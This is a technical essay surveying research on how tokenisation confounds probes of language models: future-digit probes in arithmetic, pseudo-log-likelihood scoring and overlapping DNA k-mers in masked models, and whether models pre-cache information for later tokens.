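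But the carry alone cannot account for these scores. Given how the researchers sampled the sums, a probe given only the hundreds digit and the carry into it would predict the tens digit correctly about 18 per cent of the time and the units digit about 11 per cent (a calculation not in the paper). The scores for the models that process whole numbers were 69 and 56 per cent. These models seem to have computed much more of the answer than whether there was a carry.

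The tokenisation of the question also made a large difference here, which the paper does not explain. A model that reads `147` as one token receives all its digits as soon as it attends to that token, which may make it easier to add the whole numbers at once. Having the digits available can't be the full explanation, because the same kind of model also had them in the reversed order, and the probes found little there. The rule that hidden states follow the output and not the input holds much better for the reversed order than for the usual one.

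### The same pattern in larger models

Researchers can't vary the two tokenisations separately in existing large models, but they can compare models that write numbers differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) trained linear probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit at a time, and on Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three digits in one token. The models had to add two three-digit numbers in the usual order, and the probes read the activations at the last token of the question.

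In Llama 3, all three digits of the answer were readable with high accuracy. In Mistral and Gemma, the first digit was readable and the second was partly readable, but accuracy for the third stayed below 24 per cent at every layer. These results resemble those of the small models that read and write single digits.

The paper proposes that models look only one digit ahead. To find the first digit of 147 + 293, a model only needs to see that 4 + 9 produces a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units produce a carry, and a model that ignored them would have to guess. The paper estimates that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to the 97.5 per cent that Mistral reached and the 98.0 per cent that Gemma reached with one worked example in the prompt. But the estimate treats all sums of two digits, from 0 to 18,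 as equally likely. The most common sum is 9, which comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so the rule would be right only about 95 per cent of the time, less often than either model.

The difference comes from the hard cases, where the tens add up to 9. In these sums, Mistral got the first digit right 77 per cent of the time when there was a carry from the units and 71 per cent when there wasn't. For Gemma, the figures were 81 and 86 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. So these models used some information about the units, although the probes could barely read the units digit of the answer.

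A further test shows the limit of Llama 3's apparent foresight. The model had to add six-digit numbers, so the answer took two three-digit tokens. It did well when the carry into the first token came from the digit right after it. When the carry started one place further back, as in 111,382 + 111,634, accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply. The model had handled such carries perfectly when the whole answer fitted into one token.

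Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more detailed picture of what a digit-by-digit model represents. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined the hidden states as it produced each digit of the answer. These states reflected the incoming carry and also a continuous quantity that the researchers call the *carry potential*,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

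where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

The digits after the decimal point are the rest of the answer, 651. A model with a rough estimate of Φ would therefore have some information about the next digit and almost none about the one after it. This would explain why probes find the second digit more easily than the third, though Wen and colleagues don't draw this connection. In their account, the model makes mistakes when noise pushes its estimate of Φ across a whole number. If that is right, a probe for later digits detects a by-product of estimating the carry, and its partial success does not mean the model has chosen those digits.

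### Does the model use the digits?

A readable digit may still play no part in the model's answer. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues tested this in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) by changing activations. For each digit position, they identified the MLP neurons whose activity best distinguished different additions in that position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then replaced the activations of one position's neurons with those from another sum.

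For example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the units group had exactly the intended effect in 51 per cent of sums, compared with 33 per cent for the tens group and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds group. The figures were lower for the larger Llama 3 70B, at 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent. They were between 44 and 54 per cent for OLMo 2 7B, which also writes three-digit numbers as one token. So these models use separate information about all three digits when they choose the next token.

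In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, after the layer where information about the two numbers reaches the equals sign, the hundreds group contained 70 to 90 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer. There was no units group, and the tens group was large for about four layers before shrinking drastically. The 2026 paper summarises this as a single pathway, but the short-lived tens group matters because the model may use it to check for a carry. None of the sums in this experiment had a carry, but the model has to process the tens to determine that.

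These comparisons are weaker evidence than the small models, since Llama and Gemma also differ in their training data and architecture. Singh and Strouse found another effect of number tokenisation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added more accurately when digits were grouped in threes from the right instead of from the left. Grouping from the right lines up the tokens of the question with those of the answer. The gap in accuracy was smaller in larger models.

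The number of tokens in an answer can also affect how a model represents numbers in general. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied periodic features, in which a number's vector varies in cycles, such as cycles of 2, 5 or 10. When they trained models on additions whose answers took several tokens, each token was a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed periodic features. With one-token answers, the outcome depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. This possible difference in representations may be why some probes failed on the small models with one-token answers.

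### What a failed probe leaves open

Baeumel and colleagues warn that a probe can fail to decode information that is present. Their results show that later digits were not easily accessible in the models that answered digit by digit, but the models could still encode those digits in a form that none of the probes could read. They used the more flexible probe partly because a signal that it also misses is less likely to exist.

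In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes to read the first digit of a model's answer to a three-digit addition. The linear probe had low accuracy at every layer, even though the model was about to produce that digit. Someone who relied on this probe alone would have wrongly concluded that the model had no information about its next output.

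### How often papers report number tokenisation

To find out how many researchers take these differences into account, Baeumel and colleagues surveyed papers from four major language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. They searched for titles containing "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic" and kept 120 papers that tested language models on numerical problems.

Only 11 of them, or 9.2 per cent, mentioned how the models tokenised numbers, and all 11 treated tokenisation as a matter of how the model reads its input. Another 83 compared models that write numbers digit by digit with models that use longer tokens, without pointing out the difference. Of the rest, 20 tested only one kind of model, and 6 included models whose tokenisers are not public.

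The survey is limited, as it acknowledges, by its reliance on keywords in titles and on its own classification. It also doesn't claim that tokenisation changed the results of all 83 papers. Many mathematical benchmarks let a model write out intermediate steps, which reduces how much it has to work out for any one token. But without information about the tokenisation, a reader can't judge how much it affected the results.

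The name of a model family isn't enough to identify how a model splits numbers into tokens. Llama 2 and Phi-3 write one digit per token, while their successors, Llama 3 and Phi-4, can put several digits in one token. If a probe found more "future digits" in the newer model of either family, the change of tokeniser could be the entire reason.

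## Masked models: word pieces and overlapping DNA tokens

Masked language models such as BERT learn to predict tokens that have been replaced with a mask symbol, using the text on both sides. The input includes later text, so using it is not looking ahead. But a visible token may contain part of the answer, which makes the model seem better at inferring the missing text than it is.

### Scoring a word that has several pieces

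A masked model can't score a sentence by multiplying its predictions, as a left-to-right model does, because it predicts each token with later tokens already in view. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore used a substitute called the *pseudo-log-likelihood* (PLL). To calculate it, one masks a single token, records the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct one, and repeats this for every token in the sentence S:

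PLL(S) = log P(s₁ | all other tokens) + … + log P(sₙ | all other tokens).

Researchers have used this score to study grammar, conceptual knowledge and social bias in masked models. But *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) found that the score greatly overestimates the probability of words that the tokeniser splits.

One of their examples is "The traveler lost the souvenir". BERT's tokeniser splits the last word into `so`, `##uven` and `##ir`. A traveller might lose many things, so the word is fairly hard to guess from the rest of the sentence. But when only `so` is masked, the model still has `##uven` and `##ir`, and hardly any other beginning fits. The other two pieces are just as easy to fill in, so each piece gets a high probability, and the word as a whole does too.

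Kauf and Ivanova compared this method with two others. The first, which they call left-to-right masking within the word, masks the piece to be predicted and all later pieces of the same word. The second masks the whole word every time. Both leave the rest of the sentence visible.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose "souvenir" has a probability of 1/1,024 in this sentence, which is a surprisal of 10 bits. Words that start with the piece `so` have a total probability of 1/512, half of that belongs to "souvenir", and no other likely word contains `##uven` or `##ir`. A perfect model would then give these surprisals, in bits:

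| What is masked | `so` | `##uven` | `##ir` | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the piece to be predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| That piece and later pieces of the word | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| All pieces of the word | 9 | 10 | 10 | 29 |

The original method treats the word as certain. Left-to-right masking gives the correct 10 bits, because it multiplies the pieces' probabilities as a left-to-right model does. Whole-word masking counts the surprise almost three times, because the model predicts each piece without the others.

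### Rare words that look easy

Tokenisers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones, so the original method inflates the scores of rare words in particular. Kauf and Ivanova tested BERT on 782 pairs of sentences, in which its tokeniser split 19.6 per cent of the words. Longer sentences should be less probable on average, but the original method tended to give higher scores to sentences with more tokens. All the sentences had five to seven words, so many of the extra tokens probably came from split words.

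Kauf and Ivanova also scored individual words after the neutral opening "My word is". GPT-2 gave common words higher probabilities than rare ones, as expected. BERT's scores followed word frequency much less closely under the original method, because rare words scored far too high. Left-to-right masking restored the relationship. Whole-word masking also helped, but it penalised split words too heavily. They found the same trends in two larger collections of English sentences, but the effects were weaker because BERT's tokeniser split only 8 per cent of the words there.

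The original scores show only that BERT can complete a word's spelling when given most of its letters. A researcher who trusted them would have taken them as evidence that BERT easily predicts many rare words, and perhaps that it has learned those words better than GPT-2 has.

The choice of method matters less when the two sentences being compared have most of their words in common. BLiMP is a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. Kauf and Ivanova tested two sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model with a BPE tokeniser:

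| Model | Original method | Left-to-right within words | Whole word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 84.2% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| BERT large | 84.8% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| RoBERTa base | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 86.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |

Left-to-right masking was best for every model, but it beat the original method by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The inflated scores probably cancel out when both sentences contain the same rare word. RoBERTa base's lead over BERT large still grew from 0.6 to 1.7 points. Masking everything to the right of the target, including later words, made the results much worse. BERT base fell to 58.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

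This case is mostly a related confound rather than a tokeniser leak, because the information comes from the visible text. Someone who saw the letters "uvenir" after a gap would also guess "so". The tokeniser does add a clue, because each mask symbol stands for exactly one token, so a single mask in place of a word rules out "souvenir" and every other word that the tokeniser splits. Left-to-right masking doesn't remove this clue. Kauf and Ivanova acknowledge that their method fixes the number of tokens in advance and so limits the alternatives.

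### DNA in overlapping tokens

In some DNA models, visible tokens reveal much more about the masked ones. A DNA sequence is made up of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. It has no spaces or words, so developers must choose what counts as a token. DNABERT, a BERT model that Ji and colleagues trained on the human genome in 2021, uses *k-mers*, which are stretches of k letters. A new k-mer starts at every letter, so neighbouring tokens share k − 1 letters.

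With k = 6, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible k-mers. The tokeniser turns the 13 letters GATTACAGCTCGA into eight tokens:

`GATTAC`, `ATTACA`, `TTACAG`, `TACAGC`, `ACAGCT`, `CAGCTC`, `AGCTCG`, `GCTCGA`.

If only the third token, `TTACAG`, is masked, the token before it ends in TTACA and the token after it begins with TACAG, so together they reveal all six letters. *HGDNA* (Wang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) trained a model with scattered masks of this kind, and its loss fell almost to zero.

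DNABERT avoids this by masking k tokens in a row. Masking the six middle tokens in the example leaves `GATTAC` and `GCTCGA`, which contain every letter except the A between them. All six masked tokens include that letter, so each has four possible values instead of 4,096.

Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *DNABERT-2*, give a general formula. Let l be the distance from a masked token to the nearest visible token on its left, and r the distance to the nearest one on its right. The number of options left for the masked token is

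4ⁿ, where n = min(l, r, k, max(0, l + r − k)).

Here n is the number of letters in the masked token that no visible token contains. If only one token is masked, l = r = 1, so for k = 6 the formula gives n = 0 and only one option. The third token in a run of six masked tokens has l = 3 and r = 4, which gives n = 1 and four options. All 4,096 options remain only if l and r are both at least 6, which requires masking at least five neighbours on each side.

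### How much a run of masks still leaks

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of Lost DNA Sequence Pretraining*, calculated how much of the model's task the overlap gives away. Their theorem covers a run of m masked tokens and assumes that all four letters are equally likely. The overlap removes this share of the uncertainty:

- all of it, if m is at most k − 1
- (k − 1)/m, if m is larger.

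The second part follows from counting letters. The m masked tokens contain k letters each, or mk in total. Because visible tokens overlap the masked ones, the run hides only m − k + 1 letters of the sequence. Each hidden letter occurs in k masked tokens, so k(m − k + 1) of the mk letters are unknown, a share of (m − k + 1)/m. The visible tokens reveal the remaining share, (k − 1)/m.

When DNABERT masks a run of k tokens, the leak is therefore (k − 1)/k, or five sixths for k = 6. The visible tokens reduce the uncertainty of a random 6-mer from 12 bits to 2. Longer runs leak a smaller share, about 45 per cent for 11 tokens and 10 per cent for 50, but the tokens near the ends of a run always share letters with visible neighbours.

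Tang and colleagues tried to remove the leak completely. They masked the neighbours of each target token but no longer trained the model to predict them. They also corrected an error in DNABERT's code that sometimes masked a special token at the start of the sequence. With both corrections, training failed. The model's average score on seven sets of biological tasks was 50.5, compared with 82.9 when they added the leaky predictions back. They think these easy predictions help the model early in training. But lowering the learning rate alone raised the score to 82.1, so the leak was not essential.

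In *DNABERT-2*, Zhou and colleagues instead replaced the overlapping k-mers with BPE. Their model did better than DNABERT on 23 of 28 datasets and scored 6 points higher on average across all 28. But they also changed the architecture and trained on the genomes of many species, so the tokeniser may not explain the gain. When Tang and colleagues trained smaller versions of both models on the human genome alone, DNABERT scored slightly higher, with 83.0 against 81.4. According to *DNATokenizer* (2026), current recommendations still discourage overlapping tokens for masked training.

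Zhou and colleagues write that BPE prevents information leakage. It does prevent neighbouring tokens from overlapping. But a visible neighbour can still rule out some values of a masked token, because BPE would have merged them with the neighbour or split the sequence differently. DNABERT-2 also doesn't use pre-tokenisation, so no fixed boundaries limit how far this effect reaches. The switch to BPE probably replaced a large leak with a much smaller one of the kind BPE normally causes.

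### Predicting the next DNA token

Wang and colleagues' model, HGDNA, reads overlapping 6-mers from left to right and predicts the next one. After `GATTAC`, the next token must begin with `ATTAC`, so it can only be `ATTACA`, `ATTACC`, `ATTACG` or `ATTACT`. The overlap rules out 4,092 of the 4,096 possible 6-mers but gives no information about the new letter.

The overlapping DNA tokeniser starts a new token at every letter, whatever the sequence, so its token boundaries carry no information, unlike those in left-to-right text models. The model can predict five letters with certainty because it has already read them.

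The overlap still makes the model's accuracy look impressive. A model that had learned only the overlap rule would get 25 per cent of the tokens right in a random sequence, compared with 0.02 per cent for guessing among all 4,096 tokens. The text-only baseline for this task is therefore the accuracy of predicting one letter.

Overlapping tokens may still be a good way to present DNA to a model. Wang and colleagues trained several models with 30 million parameters and tested them on a benchmark of 28 datasets. Left-to-right training with overlapping tokens scored 6.0 points higher on average than masked training with BPE, and 3.0 points higher than using single letters as tokens. The first comparison changes both the tokeniser and the training task, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

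### What DNABERT's accuracy measures

Sanabria, Hirsch and Poetsch (2024), in *Distinguishing word identity and sequence context in DNA language models*, examined DNABERT's predictions for masked tokens. The 4-mer, 5-mer and 6-mer versions were correct 53 to 55 per cent of the time. In the examples the researchers inspected, the model divided nearly all its probability among four k-mers that differed in a single letter, as the formula predicts.

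To predict a masked 6-mer, the model is really choosing one letter out of four, not one 6-mer out of 4,096, so 53 per cent accuracy is less remarkable than it sounds. Zhang, Bai and Imoto (2023), in *Investigation of the BERT model on nucleotide sequences with non-standard pre-training*, trained a version of DNABERT on the human genome with single letters as tokens. It predicted masked letters with 54.8 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the k-mer models.

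That is well above 25 per cent, so the models have learned something about the genome, though much of it may be simple. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study that predicted letters with over 50 per cent accuracy from the 14 letters around them. Its accuracy was higher in repetitive DNA and lower in regions that code for proteins.

Sanabria and colleagues also designed a test without overlap. They fine-tuned DNABERT to read 50 letters and predict which of the 256 possible four-letter sequences came next. Its accuracy was 2.4 to 3.0 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for random guessing. They conclude that DNABERT had learned very little about the wider context.

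The fall from 53 to 3 per cent exaggerates the difference, however, because the new task requires four correct letters instead of one. A model that got each letter right 54 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 8.5 per cent of the time (a calculation not in the paper). It could also use the letters on both sides, whereas the test provides only those on the left.

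Good results on a biological task also don't prove that a model has learned how k-mers work together. DNABERT distinguished real promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, from versions with their letters shuffled, scoring 0.91 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But shuffling changes which short sequences occur, so a model could do well on this test just by recognising which k-mers are present.

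### Does overlap explain the embeddings and attention?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether DNABERT's token *embeddings* reflect biology. An embedding is the vector the model looks up for a token before it processes the context. They trained a second DNABERT on about 3 billion random letters, which contain no biological information, and compared its embeddings with those of the model trained on the human genome.

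In both models, the 5-mers formed four clusters, one for each possible middle letter. Within the clusters, k-mers with the same beginning or ending were often close together. The pattern was even clearer in the model trained on random DNA, so overlap is enough to produce it. This is probably because `CTCCA` and `CTCCG` can follow the same tokens in any sequence, which gives them similar contexts. A researcher who looked only at the human model might have mistaken the clusters for a classification of DNA learned from the genome.

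The embeddings were also almost equally useful. Zhang and colleagues gave them to a small separate network to find where certain regulatory proteins attach to DNA. Over 690 datasets, the median score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.899 with embeddings from the human genome and 0.897 with those from random DNA. The complete models differed more after fine-tuning, when the one trained on the human genome reached 0.900 and the one trained on random DNA 0.862. Most of what DNABERT had learned about biology was therefore in the layers above the embeddings.

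In *Toward Understanding BERT-Like Pre-Training for DNA Foundation Models* (2023), Liang, Qiao and colleagues trained DNABERT once with overlapping 6-mers and once with non-overlapping 6-mers, then compared attention in the two models. In the middle layers of the overlapping model, masked positions attended mostly to the special token at the start of the sequence, which doesn't represent any DNA. Only the last layer attended to nearby tokens. In the non-overlapping model, attention in the middle layers was spread over many tokens.

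Liang and colleagues interpret this as a shortcut in which the last layer works out the masked tokens from their neighbours, leaving the middle layers little to learn. To test this, they gradually lengthened the masked runs during training, up to 14 tokens. Attention in the middle layers became more varied, and DNABERT's score rose from 51.8 to 65.8 out of 100 on a task involving chemical marks on the proteins that DNA winds around. The experiment changed the masking but kept the overlapping tokens, so it is better evidence for the shortcut than the attention patterns alone. By Tang and colleagues' theorem, a run of 14 tokens still leaks 5/14 of the uncertainty, or about 36 per cent.

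The original DNABERT's layers above the embeddings must have learned something useful in pretraining, though. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those layers' weights with random ones before fine-tuning, the median score on the protein-binding datasets fell from 0.900 to 0.865. Their experiment doesn't show whether the lost information was in the middle layers or only in the last few.

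## Probes for words several tokens ahead

Researchers who find information about later words in the hidden states of a GPT-style model may conclude that the model plans what it will write. The digit probes described above show one way this conclusion can be wrong, because a "later" digit may be part of the next token. In ordinary text, information about later tokens can come from a tokeniser leak, from text that is predictable anyway, or from computation the model does for later positions.

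### Where the information can come from

A tokeniser leak usually gives information only about the rest of the current word, so it cannot directly identify a word several words away. It can still give indirect evidence about later words by narrowing down the current one. In the earlier example of ` process`, `in`, the missing "g" suggests a dialect spelling, which makes other dialect spellings more likely in the rest of the text.

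Upcoming text can be predictable without any leak from tokenisation. After "Madison Square Garden is located in New", most readers would guess "York". The rest of a partly written word is often predictable too. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the Llama 2 tokeniser splits into ` n`, `ort`, `he`, `astern`. To predict `he` after "nort", a model needs some information about the whole word, and it can use the same information to predict `astern`.

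A model may also compute information that helps predict a later token but not the next one. Later positions can then retrieve it through attention. This is the closest of the three to planning. It is hard to distinguish from predictable text because the model derives both from the characters so far. A text-only baseline can reveal a leak, but it can't show whether the model computed something for the next token or a later one.

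### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to read several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an early open model with 28 layers. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The model predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", and the researchers wanted to know whether that state also contains "York" and "City".

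They started with linear probes. One predicted the later token directly, and another predicted the last-layer hidden state from which GPT-J would produce that token.

They also transplanted the hidden state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue. If it then produces "New York City", the information must have come from the transplanted state. An arbitrary prompt may not bring this information out, so they also trained a separate prompt of ten vectors for each layer, so that GPT-J's predictions after the transplant matched its original ones as closely as possible.

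The learned prompt worked best. With states from the middle layers, it predicted the token after the next one with more than 48 per cent accuracy. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, reached 20.1 per cent. These figures measure agreement with GPT-J's own predictions, which may differ from the actual text.

The results depended on the last token that the model had read. These are the accuracies for the token after the next one, using states from layer 14:

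| Last token read | Linear probe | Fixed prompt | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, begins with a space | 26.4% | 19.2% | 51.9% |
| Lowercase, no space | 21.7% | 9.2% | 32.5% |
| Punctuation | 28.7% | 16.6% | 47.8% |
| Number | 12.5% | 20.8% | 33.3% |

The learned prompt's lead over the linear probe is partly due to an extra input. To predict "York", the run with the learned prompt received both the transplanted hidden state and the token "New", while the linear probe received only the hidden state. The bigram baseline accounts for some of this advantage, but a large model can do much more with "New" than a table of word pairs can. Pal and colleagues do not report a run with the learned prompt, the token "New" and a state from some other text, which would show how much the original state contributes.

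The test positions were also easier than average, because the researchers used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This favours set phrases, names and half-finished words. Accuracy rose steeply with the model's confidence in its prediction, from 26 per cent where GPT-J was less than 30 per cent confident to 95 per cent where it was more than 90 per cent confident. One would expect this if much of the readable information came from predictable text.

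A tokeniser leak can explain very little of the result. The end of the current token could directly reveal something about the token two positions ahead only if those two tokens and the one between them belonged to the same pre-token. Among GPT-J's predictions for that position, 18.1 per cent were lowercase tokens without a leading space. Most of these probably continue a word, but many continue a word that starts after the current token, so the leak cannot explain them.

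The same figure means that word completion could account for at most 18 of the learned prompt's 48 percentage points of accuracy, even if the prompt had predicted every one of those tokens correctly. Pal and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for names of several tokens, where one might expect the best results. It was similar or slightly lower: 44, 42 and 37 per cent for the second, third and fourth token ahead.

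They did not control for word splitting. They break down the results by the token already read, not by whether the predicted token completes a word or begins a new one. They do suggest that the learned prompt does better partly because it can use information about how to complete long words, which a linear probe may not be able to access.

### Preparing for later, or leaving useful traces

Future Lens showed that a hidden state contains information about later tokens, but did not explain why. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes features at one position because they will be useful at later positions, even if they don't help predict the next token. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones.

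Training could produce pre-caching because when the model makes a poor prediction at the tenth token, the correction also passes back through attention to the computations at tokens one to nine, which can then change to suit the tenth prediction. Wu and colleagues blocked this path in what they call *myopic training*, so that training adjusted the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. The resulting model can still use whatever the earlier positions contain. Its extra loss compared with a normally trained model, the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching helps.

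They first tested a task that strongly rewards preparation. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct answer is xₙ. If it is on, the answer is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

The value sin(10xₙ) is useless at position n but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can calculate it in the first layer and add up the ten earlier values in the second. Otherwise, the second layer would have to calculate ten sines at once.

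Normally trained models learned to prepare the values. A linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) from the hidden state after the first layer, and the probe could not have calculated the sine from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear relationship. The normal models' loss, divided by p, was between 0.003 and 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Preparing the values reduced the loss even at p = 0.01, where the chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given value is about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰).

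This is clear evidence that transformers can compute things for later positions. The inputs were numbers, not text, so neither a tokeniser leak nor word splitting can explain the result.

The results for language were much less dramatic. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million parameters on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.28 |
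| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading the normal model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 with normal training and by 1.93 with myopic training. The myopic model therefore got about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without preparing for later tokens. The third model in the table could use all its computation for the next token, since another model supplied the earlier hidden states, but its loss was only 0.02 lower than with normal training. Preparing for later tokens therefore seems to have made the normally trained model only slightly less accurate on the next one. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models contain about later text.

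Pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters that were given further training, the myopia gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. The largest of these is small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much today's leading models prepare for later tokens.

A tokeniser leak is unlikely to affect the myopia gap much. Both models receive the same tokens, and the leak helps predict the next token, so the myopic model can learn to use it too. Word splitting is harder to rule out. Part of the gap could come from preparing the later pieces of a word, and the reported losses don't separate tokens that begin a word from tokens that complete one.

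### Three ways for training to create a feature

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds an explanation besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, called *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If training adjusts the weights to compute a feature at position 20, where it is useful, the same weights may also compute it at position 5, where it isn't. So a feature that doesn't help predict the next token isn't necessarily there to help predict later ones.

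For a given hidden state, they divide the training signal into three parts:

- *Direct learning* is the signal from the next token that passes through this hidden state.
- *Pre-caching* is the signal from later tokens that passes through it.
- *Circuit sharing* is all the signal that doesn't pass through it but changes the same weights.

The parts are calculated by working out the weight changes twice, once normally and once with the hidden state treated as a constant so that no signal can pass through it. The second set of changes is the circuit-sharing part. The difference between the two sets is direct learning if it comes from the next token, and pre-caching if it comes from a later one.

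They then measure how much each part contributes to a particular feature. They train a model and fit a linear probe, whose direction w represents the feature. If r* is the hidden state in the finished model and r is the hidden state at some point during training, the mismatch is

R = ½ (w · r − w · r*)².

The influence of each part is how much it alone would reduce this mismatch in one training step, and the researchers add up these influences over all of training. The probe exists only after training, so they have to train the model again with the same starting weights and data order.

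They also removed parts of the signal in small experiments. They removed pre-caching with myopic training, and circuit sharing by using one set of weights before a certain position and another after it. In one task, the model read ten random tokens and then had to produce the token that had most often followed "A". This requires the first layer to mark tokens that come after an "A", although the mark is useless while the model is still reading. Models with pre-caching got the first answer token right at least 99 per cent of the time, and models without it 76 per cent.

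#### Othello

Rofin and colleagues next examined OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and the model receives only the list of moves. Earlier researchers had found that its hidden states represent the board position, but not very reliably.

Some squares matter for the next prediction because changing the disc there would change which moves are legal. The others make no difference yet. Linear probes read the squares that matter more accurately than the others at every layer. The influences fit this result (the table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals):

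| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't matter yet, direct learning had no clear effect. Pre-caching helped, but circuit sharing seems to have contributed more. So a probe that reads such a square has found information that will be useful later, but the model probably represents it mainly because it uses the same weights throughout the game. These results come from a single training run. Every move is exactly one token, so neither a tokeniser leak nor word splitting can affect the results.

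#### Children's stories and Gemma

Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer language models on short stories for children. The myopic models had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the normal ones. They conclude that coherent text requires pre-caching. They also conclude that simple grammar does not, because probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well on both kinds of model.

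The gap of 0.76 is about six times as large as the one Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2's architecture, even though the gap should be larger in larger models. A difference in training may partly explain this. Attention retrieves information from earlier positions using two sets of weights, which produce *keys* and *values*. Wu and colleagues still trained these weights to read the earlier hidden states. Rofin and colleagues describe their version as blocking the training signal after the keys and values, so these weights learn only from the current token. This would make the myopic model worse at retrieving information from earlier tokens, as well as preventing it from preparing information for later ones. The two experiments also used different data and model sizes.

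The grammar labels did not account for word splitting, because each token received the label of its whole word. If a tokeniser split "teacher" into `teach` and `er`, the label "noun" at `teach` would depend on a piece that the model had not yet read. A probe that predicted this label correctly could be using the earlier text or information leaked by the token boundary after `teach`. This probably matters little here, since stories for young children contain few rare words.

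Retraining a large model is too expensive, so for Google's Gemma 2 2B the researchers used a substitute. They took 14,565 features from a sparse autoencoder, removed each one where it was most active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If d₁ is the change in the prediction of the next token, d₂ the change in the one after it, and so on, the score is

Q = (d₂ + d₃ + …) / d₁.

A high Q means that the feature mostly affects later tokens, which suggests pre-caching. The features with the highest scores, up to about 13,700, were for program code, such as class and method definitions. Many of the lowest-scoring features were also for code, but one, with a score of 0.011, was for the article "An".

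Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and checked which features the maps relied on. If models prepare for later tokens, the maps should rely most on features with a high Q. Instead, a feature's Q correlated negatively with how much the maps relied on it, at every distance. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

The evidence is weaker than that for two reasons. Linear maps can miss information, as the difference between the probes and the learned prompts in Future Lens suggests. The experiment also didn't separate new words from the remaining pieces of words already begun. A feature that helps complete a word affects the next token, so it has a low Q, but it also helps predict the pieces after that. Split words could therefore produce some of the negative correlation, and that part would not be evidence of planning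 across words.

### What counts as a token ahead

In all the language experiments so far, the researchers measured distance in tokens. When the Llama 2 tokeniser splits "northeastern", `astern` is three tokens after ` n` but in the same word. In a sentence of short, common words, three tokens ahead usually means three words ahead. Capital letters can also change the distance. Feucht and colleagues note that the Llama 2 tokeniser splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

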